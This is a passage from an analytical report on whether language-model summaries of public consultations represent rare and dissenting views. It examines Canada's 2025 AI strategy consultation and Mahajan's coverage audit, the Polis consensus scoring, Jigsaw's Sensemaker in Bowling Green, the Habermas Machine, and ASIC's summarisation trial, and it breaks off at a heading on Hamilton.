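
The models' average scores rose as the number of opinions increased from ten to about 100, then stayed roughly level up to 300. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets, but they did not test why.

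One likely reason is that a sample of 100 opinions already contains almost all the common arguments, and most further opinions repeat them. If 5% of people hold a view, a random sample of ten has a 40% chance of including it, and a sample of 100 has a 99% chance. Larger samples still add rare views, as the chance of including a view held by 1% of people rises from 63% with 100 opinions to 95% with 300. But, as with Consult's F1 scores, covering such a rare view barely changes the average.

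Limited space could have the same effect. If the summary stays about the same length, each new point leaves less room for the others. Asking for more sentences may not help. In a test on tweets about a drug, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's three-sentence summaries were fairer than its one-sentence or five-sentence summaries.

The models may also overlook points in long inputs. Researchers could test whether this or a lack of space limits the scores by letting the summary grow with the number of distinct points. If scores then kept rising beyond 100 opinions, space was probably the main constraint. Otherwise, the model was probably missing points it had room to include.

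The scoring method may explain some of the early rise. The average includes informativeness, and a summary of ten opinions has less information to convey than a summary of 100, even if it represents all ten people perfectly.

Summaries can also leave out more people as a consultation grows, even if their average coverage stays the same. A summary that misses the main point of 10% of respondents leaves out ten people when 100 respond and 5,000 when 50,000 do.

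## The audit of Canada's AI strategy consultation

In October 2025, the Canadian government asked the public to help shape a new national AI strategy. It used language models to analyse the responses and draft parts of its report. It published the responses along with the report, so outsiders could check the government's summary against what people had written.

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Sachit Mahajan, 2026) compares two of the official summaries with the responses behind them. The first version, from April 2026, concluded that the summaries represented people less well than six randomly chosen responses would have. The revised version reverses that result. The official summaries scored higher than random text of exactly the same length, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding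 model used. The revised version still finds that the summaries covered some views much less well than others.

### How the ministry produced its report

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) ran the consultation for 30 days. It received over 64,600 answers from 11,383 people to 26 questions on eight subjects, including research, education and security. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), this was the largest public consultation in the ministry's history. About 83% of respondents wrote as individuals and the rest for organisations. An expert task force also submitted 32 reports.

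ISED first ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. It then built a "classification pipeline" from four language models: Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and sub-themes, and staff reviewed the results at several stages. ISED says it used the pipeline's output when drafting the report, with parts "paraphrased or taken directly".

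ISED defends the method mainly by saying that the models let it report months sooner than traditional methods would have, and that human reviewers made sure the analysis was accurate and represented all perspectives. Outside researchers advised on the method and suggested a way to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". ISED also says the pipeline sorted at least 90% of responses correctly.

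That last figure covers only the sorting of answers into categories, not the written summaries. An error rate of 10% would put about 6,460 of the 64,600 answers in the wrong category. As with Consult's scores, a high average could hide a rare view that the models missed every time.

### What critics objected to

In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, an opinion piece for the technology news site BetaKit, University of Alberta political scientist Blair Attard-Frost complained that ISED had not disclosed its prompts, its classification criteria or how its reviewers checked the results. ISED also did not say which passages came directly from a model. Attard-Frost pointed out that the report recommends both robust regulation and faster, lighter rules without indicating how many people wanted each, and called the result "a false consensus".

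In *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, BetaKit's journalists tried to supply the missing numbers by counting keywords. Words about AI's economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about its harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms came up in 27% and productivity in 21%. When the journalists asked how the ministry had weighted the responses, the minister's office referred them to the published report and data.

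A keyword count records what people mentioned but not what they thought of it, so a response doubting that AI will bring economic growth still counts as a mention of benefits. The most common group of words was "ethics" and its variants, but some respondents may have been repeating the consultation's own wording, since one question asks how research can remain "ethically grounded". BetaKit's figures are good evidence that harms were a major subject, but they don't show that the public was evenly split.

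The legal scholar Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, credited ISED for disclosing its use of AI and for publishing the data immediately, without which the criticism would have been much harder to make. Her colleague Michael Geist ran the task force's reports through two other models, got different results from ISED's, and argued that the ministry had softened the findings to suggest agreement. He tested the task force's reports, not the public's answers, and two models can disagree without either being right. Scassa adds that people also slant summaries, but that describing a technological method can make the result look more objective than it is.

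Scassa also described how calls for regulation became weaker over the course of the report. The passages on individual subjects mention "strict regulation, penalties for non-compliance" and liability laws. The conclusion instead describes a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance, supported by certification, audits and public education. It still mentions liability laws under security but omits the penalties.

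ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, the web page that introduces the report, leaves out still more. The report says that "skepticism runs deep" about efforts to build up Canadian AI companies and, on public trust, that many respondents expressed strong scepticism towards generative AI. The web page reduces each subject to a few bullet points, which include neither remark. An official who read only this page would learn which risks the government should address, such as bias and job losses, but not that many respondents distrusted the technology.

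Some opponents are missing from the data. Over 150 people and organisations signed an open letter that criticised the short deadline and the make-up of the task force. Scassa reports that the group behind the letter said it would boycott the consultation, and that it set up a rival one. Comparing the official summary with the official responses can't show what those people would have written.

### How the audit measures coverage

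Mahajan, a computational social scientist at ETH Zurich, examined two of the eight subjects, "education and skills" and "safe AI and public trust". The ministry's report summarises each in six sentences. After removing answers of fewer than five words, answers in French, near-duplicates and off-topic text, Mahajan had 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust. Because 2,392 people wrote about both, these 5,253 responses come from 2,861 people, about a quarter of those who took part.

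Mahajan joined each person's answers on a subject, up to three of them, into a single text. An OpenAI model then converted that text into an embedding of 3,072 numbers, and did the same for each sentence of the summary. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. A person's coverage score is their similarity to the nearest of the six sentences:

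*c*(*i*) = max over *j* of cos(**e**ᵢ, **s**ⱼ)

Here **e**ᵢ is the embedding of person *i*'s response and **s**ⱼ is the embedding of sentence *j*. Suppose a resident's response about the road closure has similarities of 0.61, 0.35, 0.30, 0.42, 0.28 and 0.33 to the six sentences of the council's summary. Her coverage score is 0.61, and the other five numbers have no effect on it.

Mahajan counts a person as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. The average was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust, so the cut-offs were about 0.39 and 0.42.

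Mahajan grouped the responses by meaning to see whose scores were low, using k-means, the clustering method that the Department for Transport also tried. This produced nine clusters for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o mini named each cluster based on the ten responses closest to its centre.

The audit compares the official summaries with a baseline. In the first version, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage, repeating the process 2,000 times.

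### The April results and the revised comparison

The first version classified 421 people as excluded on education and 422 on trust. They were concentrated in a few clusters.

| Subject | Cluster | Responses | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
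| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0% |
| Education | All nine clusters | 2,496 | 16.9% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | All seven clusters | 2,757 | 15.3% |

The baseline was six random responses, which had an average coverage of 0.565 on education and 0.579 on trust. The official summaries scored 9.1% and 8.0% lower. Mahajan said that nobody should publish random responses as a policy document, but argued that a competent summary should score higher than they do.

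The comparison was unfair to the ministry because it set six sentences from the official report against six randomly drawn responses. Each response is a whole text, often with several points, so six responses will usually contain more text than six sentences, which makes their embeddings more likely to resemble somebody's views. The drawn responses also have the same informal style as the responses they are compared with, while the report is written in the language of government.

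The statistical evidence was also weaker than Mahajan reported. He gave a p-value under 0.001 for the official summaries scoring below the random draws, but the education summary was only about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the draws follow a bell curve, about one in 60 would score that low.

A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. On this measure, the official summaries were also further from the responses than the random draws were, but only by about 1.6 standard deviations on education and 0.8 on trust, gaps that could easily be due to chance.

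In the revised version, Mahajan compared the summaries with random text of exactly the same length. According to the abstract, reproduced in the research digest The Living Library, the official summaries then had higher average coverage. This contradicts the claim that they were worse than random text, although with some embedding models they were not significantly better.

### Why about 16% of people count as excluded

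In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the average, so the overall exclusion rates of 16.9% and 15.3% provide almost no information about the quality of the summaries. Moving the cut-off also gives rates close to those of a bell curve, particularly on education.

| Cut-off below the average | Bell curve | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
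| 0.5 standard deviations | 30.9% | 31.8% | 26.4% |
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

If the ministry had written a far better summary of the education responses that raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the average would have risen from 0.514 to 0.714 and the cut-off from 0.39 to 0.59. The same 421 people would still have counted as excluded. The count would also have been 421 if a much worse summary had lowered every score equally.

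Mahajan chose a relative cut-off to avoid picking an arbitrary fixed one, so "excluded" means covered substantially less well than other people. This makes the cut-off suitable for comparing groups within a consultation. If 15.3% of everyone falls below it but 88.1% of one cluster does, that cluster is unusually far from the summary. The overall rate doesn't show that 15.3% of the public went unheard. Because the cut-off is relative, a government that published its overall exclusion rate as a measure of performance would get roughly the same figure every time.

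Low scores will also inevitably concentrate somewhat in certain clusters, because the clusters and the coverage scores come from the same embeddings, so the useful finding is which clusters are furthest from the summary.

### What similarity to a sentence can miss

A single embedding has to represent everything a person wrote. As in clustering, one sentence about ambulances may barely affect the embedding of a response that is mostly about safer walking, so the score would be about the same whether or not the summary mentioned ambulances. If a respondent makes three separate points and the summary covers each in a different sentence, the score can be low even though nothing was left out, because it measures only the similarity between one of those sentences and the whole response.

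Faithful rewording can also lower the score, and the same risk applies to DeliberationJudge. For example, Mahajan notes that if a respondent writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, a summary might report this as concern about job losses. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the summary left someone out.

The opposite error, a high coverage score for a view the summary omits, is harder to notice. Embeddings capture a text's subject much more reliably than whether it is for or against something. "The government should run an AI literacy campaign" and "the government's AI literacy campaign would be propaganda" share a subject and most of their words, so the second might receive a high coverage score even if the summary reports only the first.

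Coverage did not simply fall as scepticism rose, which matters for the claim that the summaries excluded dissent. In one cluster labelled as sceptical, only 0.7% of people counted as excluded, compared with 34.5% in the cluster on holistic education and community engagement, whose name doesn't suggest opposition to AI. But the 0.7% rate doesn't prove that the ministry represented those sceptics properly, because they may have scored well by discussing the same subjects as the summary while disagreeing with it.

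The last sentence of the trust summary says that many respondents "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and wanted strict regulation, yet 88.1% of the cluster on distrust in technology and oversight fell below the cut-off. Those respondents may have distrusted regulators as well, in which case a sentence about demands for regulation misses their point, or they may have expressed the same scepticism in blunter words. The score is low in both cases, so somebody has to read the responses to tell which explanation is right.

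Mahajan tried to measure stance separately by asking GPT-4o mini to compare each summary sentence with the ten responses nearest to it. On education, the model classified four of the six sentences as softening what people had said and one as reversing it. The sentence classified as a reversal stated that respondents emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training. The nearest respondents wanted critical thinking to replace training in AI, so the sentence seems closer to softening their view than reversing it. Mahajan ran each comparison five times and discarded the stance results for trust because they differed too often between runs. Even where the runs agreed, the classifications could still be wrong.

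### Thirty phrases against two thousand

The first version also compared vocabulary, using software to extract 30 key phrases from each official summary and 2,272 distinct ones from the education responses. About 77% of the education summary's phrases matched a phrase from the respondents, but only 13.2% of the respondents' phrases matched one in the summary. For trust, the figures were 83% and 18.2%. Mahajan called this "inconsistent with good-faith compression" and argued that the summary used the public's language but left out most of its ideas.

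Any short summary would produce such a pattern. If each summary phrase could match only one of the respondents' 2,272 phrases, 30 summary phrases could cover at most 1.3% of them. The reported 13.2% is about 300 phrases, so the 23 summary phrases with a match must have matched about 13 each on average. If all 30 had matched at that rate, the share would still have been only 17%. The count also gives a phrase used by one person the same weight as one used by hundreds, so it can't show whether a summary omits a common concern or a thousand incidental remarks.

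The revised abstract omits the accusation of bad faith and says, more cautiously, that short summaries may reflect some submissions more closely than others.

### Who wrote the poorly covered responses

Mahajan also looked for features of a response that predicted low coverage. After adjustment for other features of the text, the shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than others, roughly a third of a standard deviation. Responses that used assertive words such as "must" and "essential" scored about 0.02 higher. This fits the worry that summaries favour people who write like officials. However, an embedding of a short text is based on less information, so the scores may understate how well the summary covered brief responses. Mahajan had no data on respondents' education or language, and warns against reading these results as strictly causal.

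People who scored low on one subject were more likely to score low on the other. Of the 2,392 people who wrote about both, 154 fell below the cut-off on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan suggests that some citizens may be "structurally invisible" to AI summaries because of how they write. It is equally plausible that their opinions explain the overlap, since a person who rejects AI in education will probably also reject it when asked about trust.

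Individual scores are too unstable to settle this. When Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, each gave the same result as the original on whether a person was excluded in 86% to 91% of cases. Most of these matches are people whom neither model excludes. If the original and another model each exclude about 16% of people, the other model would exclude only half to three-quarters of the people the original excluded.

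Mahajan released an open-source tool, the Co-creation Provenance Lab, with the paper. The tool can generate pages on which citizens check whether a summary represented their submission, but many of them could get a different answer if it used a different model. It also lets officials revise a summary and see how the scores change. That could help them find neglected views, but they could also raise the scores by using respondents' wording without reporting what the respondents wanted.

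### Uneven coverage, and better summaries of the same length

Which groups have the lowest coverage is much more stable than the individual scores. The same clusters were poorly covered under all three embedding models, and changing the cut-off did not change the ranking of clusters. On education, the three worst-covered clusters contained about a third of the respondents but 94% of those below the cut-off. In the revised version, low coverage is again concentrated around criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight, while several better-covered areas had few or no responses below the cut-off.

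The text of the education summary also supports this finding, without relying on embeddings. It opens by saying that respondents "had a clear view" that Canada needs both broad digital literacy and advanced AI expertise. Yet three of Mahajan's clusters, containing 864 of the 2,496 responses, have labels that describe scepticism towards AI in education, opposition to AI in society or criticism of educational technology. Each label is based on ten responses, so some of the 864 respondents may not have been opponents. Even so, up to about a third of respondents may have objected to the premise, which is hard to reconcile with a "clear view". The summary lists their concerns about jobs, the environment and "cognitive dependency", but presents them as reasons for "human-centred education" rather than reasons to keep AI out of schools.

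It is less certain that language models caused the problem. The first version attributes it to a structural property of AI summarisation, but Mahajan compared only the raw responses with the final report. The loss could have happened when the models sorted the answers or drafted the text, or when officials edited it. Mahajan also had no summary written entirely by people for comparison, and human authors writing six sentences might have made the same choices.

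The six-sentence limit does not fully explain the uneven coverage either. According to the abstract in The Living Library, Mahajan's revised version builds alternative summaries of the same length from passages copied from the responses. The method selects passages using some responses and tests them on others, so the summaries can't score well merely by quoting the people they are scored on. These alternatives raised average coverage and the coverage of the people with the lowest scores.

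The method selected the alternatives for the same quality it then scored, which gave them an advantage, and a string of quotations might serve a minister badly in other ways. But the alternatives show that the official wording could have used its space better. The education summary, for example, recommends AI education in schools and lifelong learning in one sentence, and a literacy strategy, workplace training and public campaigns in another. Merging the two would leave room to report that some respondents objected to AI in schools because they feared data exploitation and corporate control. Those were among the main arguments in the educational technology cluster, whose 173 responses are few enough for an official to read in full before wording the sentence.

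## Platforms that record participants' votes alongside the summary

Some online platforms let participants vote on one another's points, so readers can check claims about agreement in a language model's summary against the votes. In a consultation without voting, if ten of 1,000 respondents mention an ambulance route, readers can't tell whether the other 990 disagree with them or didn't think of it.

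### How Polis works

Polis, the best known of these platforms, is open-source software used by public bodies in Taiwan, Finland, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. The organiser starts a conversation with short statements, such as "Close the street to through traffic". Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to statements, but they can add their own, in up to 140 characters, for others to vote on.

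Polis then groups people who voted alike. It turns each person's votes into a position on a two-dimensional map and divides the map with k-means, the clustering method described earlier. The groups therefore reflect opinions, not age, disability or language. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the software always looks for two to five groups, and that about three-quarters of the conversations ended with two.

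Voting separates how many people raised a point from how many agree with it. If only one resident writes "The closure would cut an ambulance route" and 600 of 1,000 participants agree, the council can see that most participants share the concern, whereas a count of mentions would record it once.

### The group-informed consensus score

Polis ranks statements by a score called group-informed consensus. The software estimates the chance that a random member of each group agrees with a statement, then multiplies these chances together, according to *Group Informed Consensus* by The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis. The project designed the score to prevent a "tyranny of the majority".

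Suppose the road closure splits participants into a group of 900 and a group of 100.

| Statement | Agreement among the 900 | Agreement among the 100 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street to all through traffic | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Close it, but let emergency vehicles through | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Delay the decision for a year | 30% | 100% | 37% | 0.30 |

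The first statement has the most support and the lowest score, because most of the smaller group reject it. (Polis also adds one to the number of agreements and two to the number of votes, which steadies the estimate when there are few votes but hardly matters here.)

The third statement ranks above the first although only 37% of people back it. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that this tilt towards smaller groups comes from the formula itself. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. The score is 0.36 if 60% of each group approves, but it reaches its maximum of 0.43 when all 30 members of the small group and only 30 members of the large group approve. A high score therefore doesn't mean that most people agree, and a report should give the agreement rates beside it.

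The score protects opponents of a statement only if the software has identified them as a group. For example, suppose two groups of 500 disagree about traffic, and each has 50 disabled members. If all 100 disabled participants reject the statement "Remove all parking from the street" and 90% of everyone else accept it, agreement is 81% in both groups and the score is 0.66, which looks like broad consensus. If the disabled participants had formed their own group, the score would have been about zero.

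Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single division for this reason. To score a statement, they propose splitting people by how they voted on each of the other statements in turn, scoring the statement across every split, and averaging the results. In their tests, this method was much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method. It would still do little to help the disabled participants, because if only one statement in 100 separates them from everyone else, that split makes up 1% of the average.

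The groups are also hard to check. Polis begins each calculation from the result of the last one and doesn't save the steps in between, so Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data. When he clustered the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither grouping is necessarily better, but a statement's score depends on which one the organiser uses. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary from an algorithm based on voting theory than by the one from Polis.

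### Which statements people get to see

A rare view can be lost well before anyone calculates a score. Participants in the conversations that Gelauff could classify submitted 37,366 statements, and organisers rejected 45% of them. About 55% of the statements never received a vote from anyone except their author. A few large conversations account for much of that share, and in a typical conversation other people voted on almost nine in ten statements. Polis doesn't tell authors whether the organiser has accepted or rejected their statement.

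Organisers don't seem to have rejected statements mainly for being unpopular. On rejected statements that already had at least ten votes, participants passed more often than on comparable statements but did not disagree significantly more often, which suggests that the wording was unclear or irrelevant. The same check is impossible for statements that organisers rejected before anyone voted.

When organisers accept more statements, each participant tends to vote on a smaller share of them. The typical participant voted on 93% of statements where the list was short, but on 15% in conversations where organisers kept admitting new ones. If ten people would support the ambulance statement and each votes on a random 15% of the list, there is a 20% chance that none of them votes on it. An organiser who wants every statement considered therefore has to limit the number by rejecting or merging some.

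Polis is also designed to favour new statements, statements that divide the groups, and statements that people agree with when it chooses what to show next. If two statements have ten votes each and are otherwise alike, one that everybody accepted is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everybody rejected. An objection that the first few voters dislike may therefore reach few of the people who share it. A bug removed these priorities between March 2025 and July 2026, so conversations in that period showed statements more evenly than the designers intended.

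### Model summaries of Polis votes

Small, Vendrov, Durmus and colleagues, several of them developers of Polis, reported early tests of Anthropic's Claude on Polis data in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). They used the model to help run, moderate and summarise conversations. Summarising was the most promising use, but the amount of text the model could read at once limited the quality. The risks they discussed included false or biased summaries and simulated opinions replacing real ones. Newer models can read far more text at once, which eases that limit but not the risks.

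Sensemaker, from Google's Jigsaw unit, is now the most prominent tool of this kind. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, a model first sorts the statements into topics and subtopics, then describes up to five themes in each subtopic using only the statements' text. For the sections on common ground and differences of opinion, the software picks statements by their votes alone, and the model summarises them. These sections include citations to the statements they summarise, so a reader can look up the wording and the votes.

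Two features of the design affect how rare views are reported. Statements with fewer than 20 votes can't appear in the sections on agreement, which prevents two favorable votes from being presented as consensus but also excludes an idea submitted in the last days. The overview, which is the part a busy official is most likely to read, doesn't draw on those sections. Its percentages are shares of statements rather than people, so "Arts and Culture (17%)" means that 17% of statements concerned the subject, and a few people could have written many of them.

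Jigsaw says it has checked the output for invented content, by hand and with model judges, but its documentation gives no error rate. The only figure it gives is that repeated runs put statements in the same topics about 90% of the time, which measures consistency, not accuracy.

### Bowling Green, Kentucky

Jigsaw's first large live test was in Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green. Between 14 February and 17 March 2025, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes on 3,940 ideas for the area's next 25 years, according to the public report, *We Asked. You answered*.

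That comes to about 131 votes per person, or 3% of the ideas, and about 263 votes per idea. If those who voted on an idea were typical of the participants, 263 votes are enough to estimate its support to within about six percentage points. But they are too few to find a small group, because if 79 people (1% of the participants) felt strongly about an idea, only two or three of them would have voted on it.

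Moderators had already removed a large share of what people wrote. In *BG 2050*, published in the local newspaper, Horowitz (2025) reported that residents had submitted about 5,500 statements by early March and that nearly 3,500 remained after moderation, which mainly removed redundant statements. As with campaign letters, a near-duplicate can contain a detail that the original lacks.

The report marks its AI-written passages with an asterisk and shows how many ideas fell under each subtopic, so readers can check the passages against the counts. The AI-written passage on equity and inclusion names immigrant and refugee integration, cultural diversity, economic empowerment, accessibility and racial equity. It doesn't name support for LGBTQ+ residents, which was the subject of 21 ideas. Racial equity also had 21, while accessibility and economic empowerment had 18 each. The phrase "welcoming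 and inclusive community" may have been meant to cover support for LGBTQ+ residents, but a reader would not guess that. Horowitz had listed a "Fairness Ordinance" among the subjects residents raised, which is the usual name in Kentucky for a local law against discrimination towards LGBTQ+ people.

The passage on education mentions special education, the subject of five ideas, but omits early childhood education, the subject of 25. The choice of topics seems to follow neither the number of ideas nor any stated rule.

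Residents could still find the missing subject in the chart, and the organisers published all the ideas and votes. But they stored no demographic data, so nobody can test whether the summary served disabled people or recent immigrants as well as it served others.

Volunteers in eight groups then reviewed the public's ideas and combined them with their own, and a consultancy condensed their recommendations into the nine priority initiatives in Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). The plan lists "inclusive" among the area's values and promises career programmes for veterans and "New Americans", but none of its short descriptions of the initiatives mentions LGBTQ+ residents or the ordinance. The AI-written passage may not have influenced this, since the volunteers had the full data and priorities of their own. The plan doesn't list the ideas they considered and rejected, so a resident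 can't tell at what stage a particular idea was dropped.

Most of the claims about the project's success come from the vendor. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* states that the tool saved an average of 28 days of work and that 83% of residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. Residents' expectations are not evidence that the report was accurate, and the report includes an instruction to verify its conclusions before using them for decisions.

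A national successor, We the People, used the same platform with around 2,500 Americans. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* quotes the pollster Scott Rasmussen as saying that participants came from every congressional district and were representative by age, race, party and education. A representative sample makes the vote totals more meaningful than those from volunteers, but it doesn't make the model's summary more faithful to them.

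### Uses in Taiwan, Japan and California

Group agreement rates are less stable when few people vote. In December 2024 the Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan used Polis to discuss the regulation of AI. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 104 people voted online and the software found five groups. The groups averaged about 21 people, so one vote could change a group's agreement rate by almost five percentage points. vTaiwan then took the most divisive statements to a workshop in Taipei, where 44 people discussed them face to face. This serves dissenting views better than ranking statements by consensus, which puts them last.

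Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, has users in Taiwan and Japan. A model extracts separate claims from free text, groups similar ones and links each to the participant's own words. The engineer Takahiro Anno used it to analyse public comments during his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. The links make it easy to check whether a participant's words support a claim. It is harder to check whether the summary leaves anything out, because a claim that the model never extracted has no link to follow. Without votes, nobody can tell how many people share a claim that only one person made.

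California launched Engaged California in February 2025 and first used it to ask people affected by that year's Los Angeles fires about the recovery. Participation numbers measure the reach of such a programme, but checking whether its summaries are faithful would require comparing them with the comments.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, a system in which participants judge and correct the model's text themselves. It is designed to produce a statement that a group will endorse, rather than to record every opinion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with the system involving 5,734 people in the UK.

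Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each round had the same steps:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system kept the draft that won this simulated election.
3. It repeated the process to produce several such winners, which the participants ranked themselves.
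4. Each person privately wrote a critique of the top-ranked statement.
5. The model revised the statement in the light of the critiques, and the group ranked the new versions.

In a separate comparison, participants saw one statement from the system and one from a trained human mediator, without a round of critiques. They preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters thought the system's statements captured the majority's view better, but found no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

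The critiques made a clear difference. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply liked the newer text, or valued it because they had worked on it, Tessler and colleagues ran a further test with 245 people, who wrote critiques and then ranked revisions from a system that had received them and from one that had not. The groups gave higher rankings to the revisions that drew on their critiques.

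To measure the minority's influence, the researchers divided each group by whether people had initially agreed or disagreed with a position. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which converts each opinion and the winning statement into embeddings, then estimates what mixture of the opinions best reproduces the statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that the first statements weighted the minority roughly in proportion to its size, and that the revised ones gave it more than proportional weight.

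This is the best experimental evidence that a chance to object can restore a dissenting view. But it comes from a small group, in which even a lone dissenter supplies a fifth of the input. In a consultation with 1,000 responses, the ten people who raise the ambulance route are 1%, and the experiment did not test a minority that small. Its measure, like other embedding scores, is also poor at distinguishing support from opposition.

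Chooi and colleagues add that the minority had influence only on average, and that the system's voting rule doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slim majority prefers the insulting one, the insulting one wins. They propose a rule that would let a minority block such a statement. It is one of several algorithms that formally guarantee representation.

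Groups also became less divided, and support for the majority's position grew, even as the revised statements gave more weight to the minority's words. This may be because people learned from one another. But they may also have trusted the system because they thought it objective, without understanding the choices its designers had made. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern in a letter to *Science*, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If such people stay away, their views will be missing from the input that the model summarises.

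### Letting people correct the account during a meeting

The Dutch company Dembrane makes software that records a meeting, writes an account of it, and lets the people in the room correct that account on the spot. The case for its accuracy rests on the company's own statements. The closest independent support is the Habermas Machine's test of critiques, which used typed opinions rather than recorded conversation.

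A speaker who makes corrections on the spot can catch errors that a later reviewer can't. If the software transcribes "the ambulance can't get through" as "the ambulance can get through", the summary will match the transcript, and only the speaker will know that both are wrong. She also knows what she meant, which a similarity score can't establish.

A participant has to notice an error in the summary and be willing to object to it. The Habermas Machine collected critiques in private, whereas at a meeting she may have to contradict an account that her neighbours have just approved. Someone who reads slowly, or in a second language, has less chance to notice and challenge an error before the meeting ends. An organiser could reduce both problems by sending each participant the passage based on their own words and accepting corrections privately for a few days.

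A point in a corrected account can still be lost later. If a council holds 50 table discussions and a model merges the 50 accounts into one report, the ambulance route may get a full sentence in one account and be missing from the report. The councillors would then read only the merged report, which the residents at that table would not have approved unless the council also let them check it.

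## Trials in other governments and comparison with human analysts

A language model's summary that omits some views may still be better than what staff would have written without the model. Two trials, one by Australia's financial regulator and one with a New Zealand council, compared a model's summaries with those of staff. Staff wrote the better summaries in both, by a wide margin in Australia and a narrow one in New Zealand. Both trials used models from 2023, and neither measured how often staff leave out rare views.

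### Which people, and who checks

Whether a model outperforms human analysts depends on how many people read each response and what they check. Suppose, with invented figures, that a long response to the road consultation mentions the ambulance route in passing. An analyst detects the remark 70% of the time and a model 80% of the time, and each misses it independently of the other.

| Who reads the response | Chance that someone notices the remark |
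|---|---|
| One analyst | 70% |
| Two analysts, separately | 91% |
| A model alone | 80% |
| A model, with staff checking only what it wrote | 80% |
| A model and one analyst, separately | 94% |

The model is better than one analyst and worse than two. A team of any size also has a figure of 70% if only one person reads each response. Adding a reviewer to the model reduces omissions only if the reviewer also reads the responses, which is the slow part of the work. The combined figures would be lower if people and models tended to miss the same remarks, such as those worded indirectly.

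### The Australian regulator's trial

In January and February 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) hired Amazon Web Services to test whether a model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Amazon tried several models and chose Meta's Llama 2 70B. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, Amazon gave the model five submissions and asked it for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers.

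Five ASIC employees scored the model's summaries alongside summaries by staff, without knowing that a model had written any of them. The staff summaries earned 61 of 75 points (81%) and the model's earned 35 (47%), according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The model did worse on every criterion. However, three assessors said afterwards that they had suspected the trial involved AI, which may have influenced their marks.

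interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at summarising* reproduces the assessors' comments, which describe failures of coverage, proportionality and support. The model missed one firm's central point, opened a summary with a minor recommendation about government procurement, and wrongly presented a firm's remarks on legal professional privilege as remarks on conflicts of interest. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the output was bland but not misleading, but Amazon's draft report noted misleading information in some summaries.

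These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The testers spent only one week adjusting the model and its prompts, and Amazon pointed out that other promising models had appeared during the trial. Developers have since released several generations of much stronger models, which would almost certainly be better at finding a firm's central point. ASIC discontinued the experiment, according to IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test*, so there is no later score on the same submissions to measure the improvement.

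Even with a current model, the trial would show little about whether summaries preserve rare views. Llama 2 summarised each submission separately, so no summary had to fit both a point made by one firm and a point made by hundreds of people.

### Hamilton's planners and GPT-4

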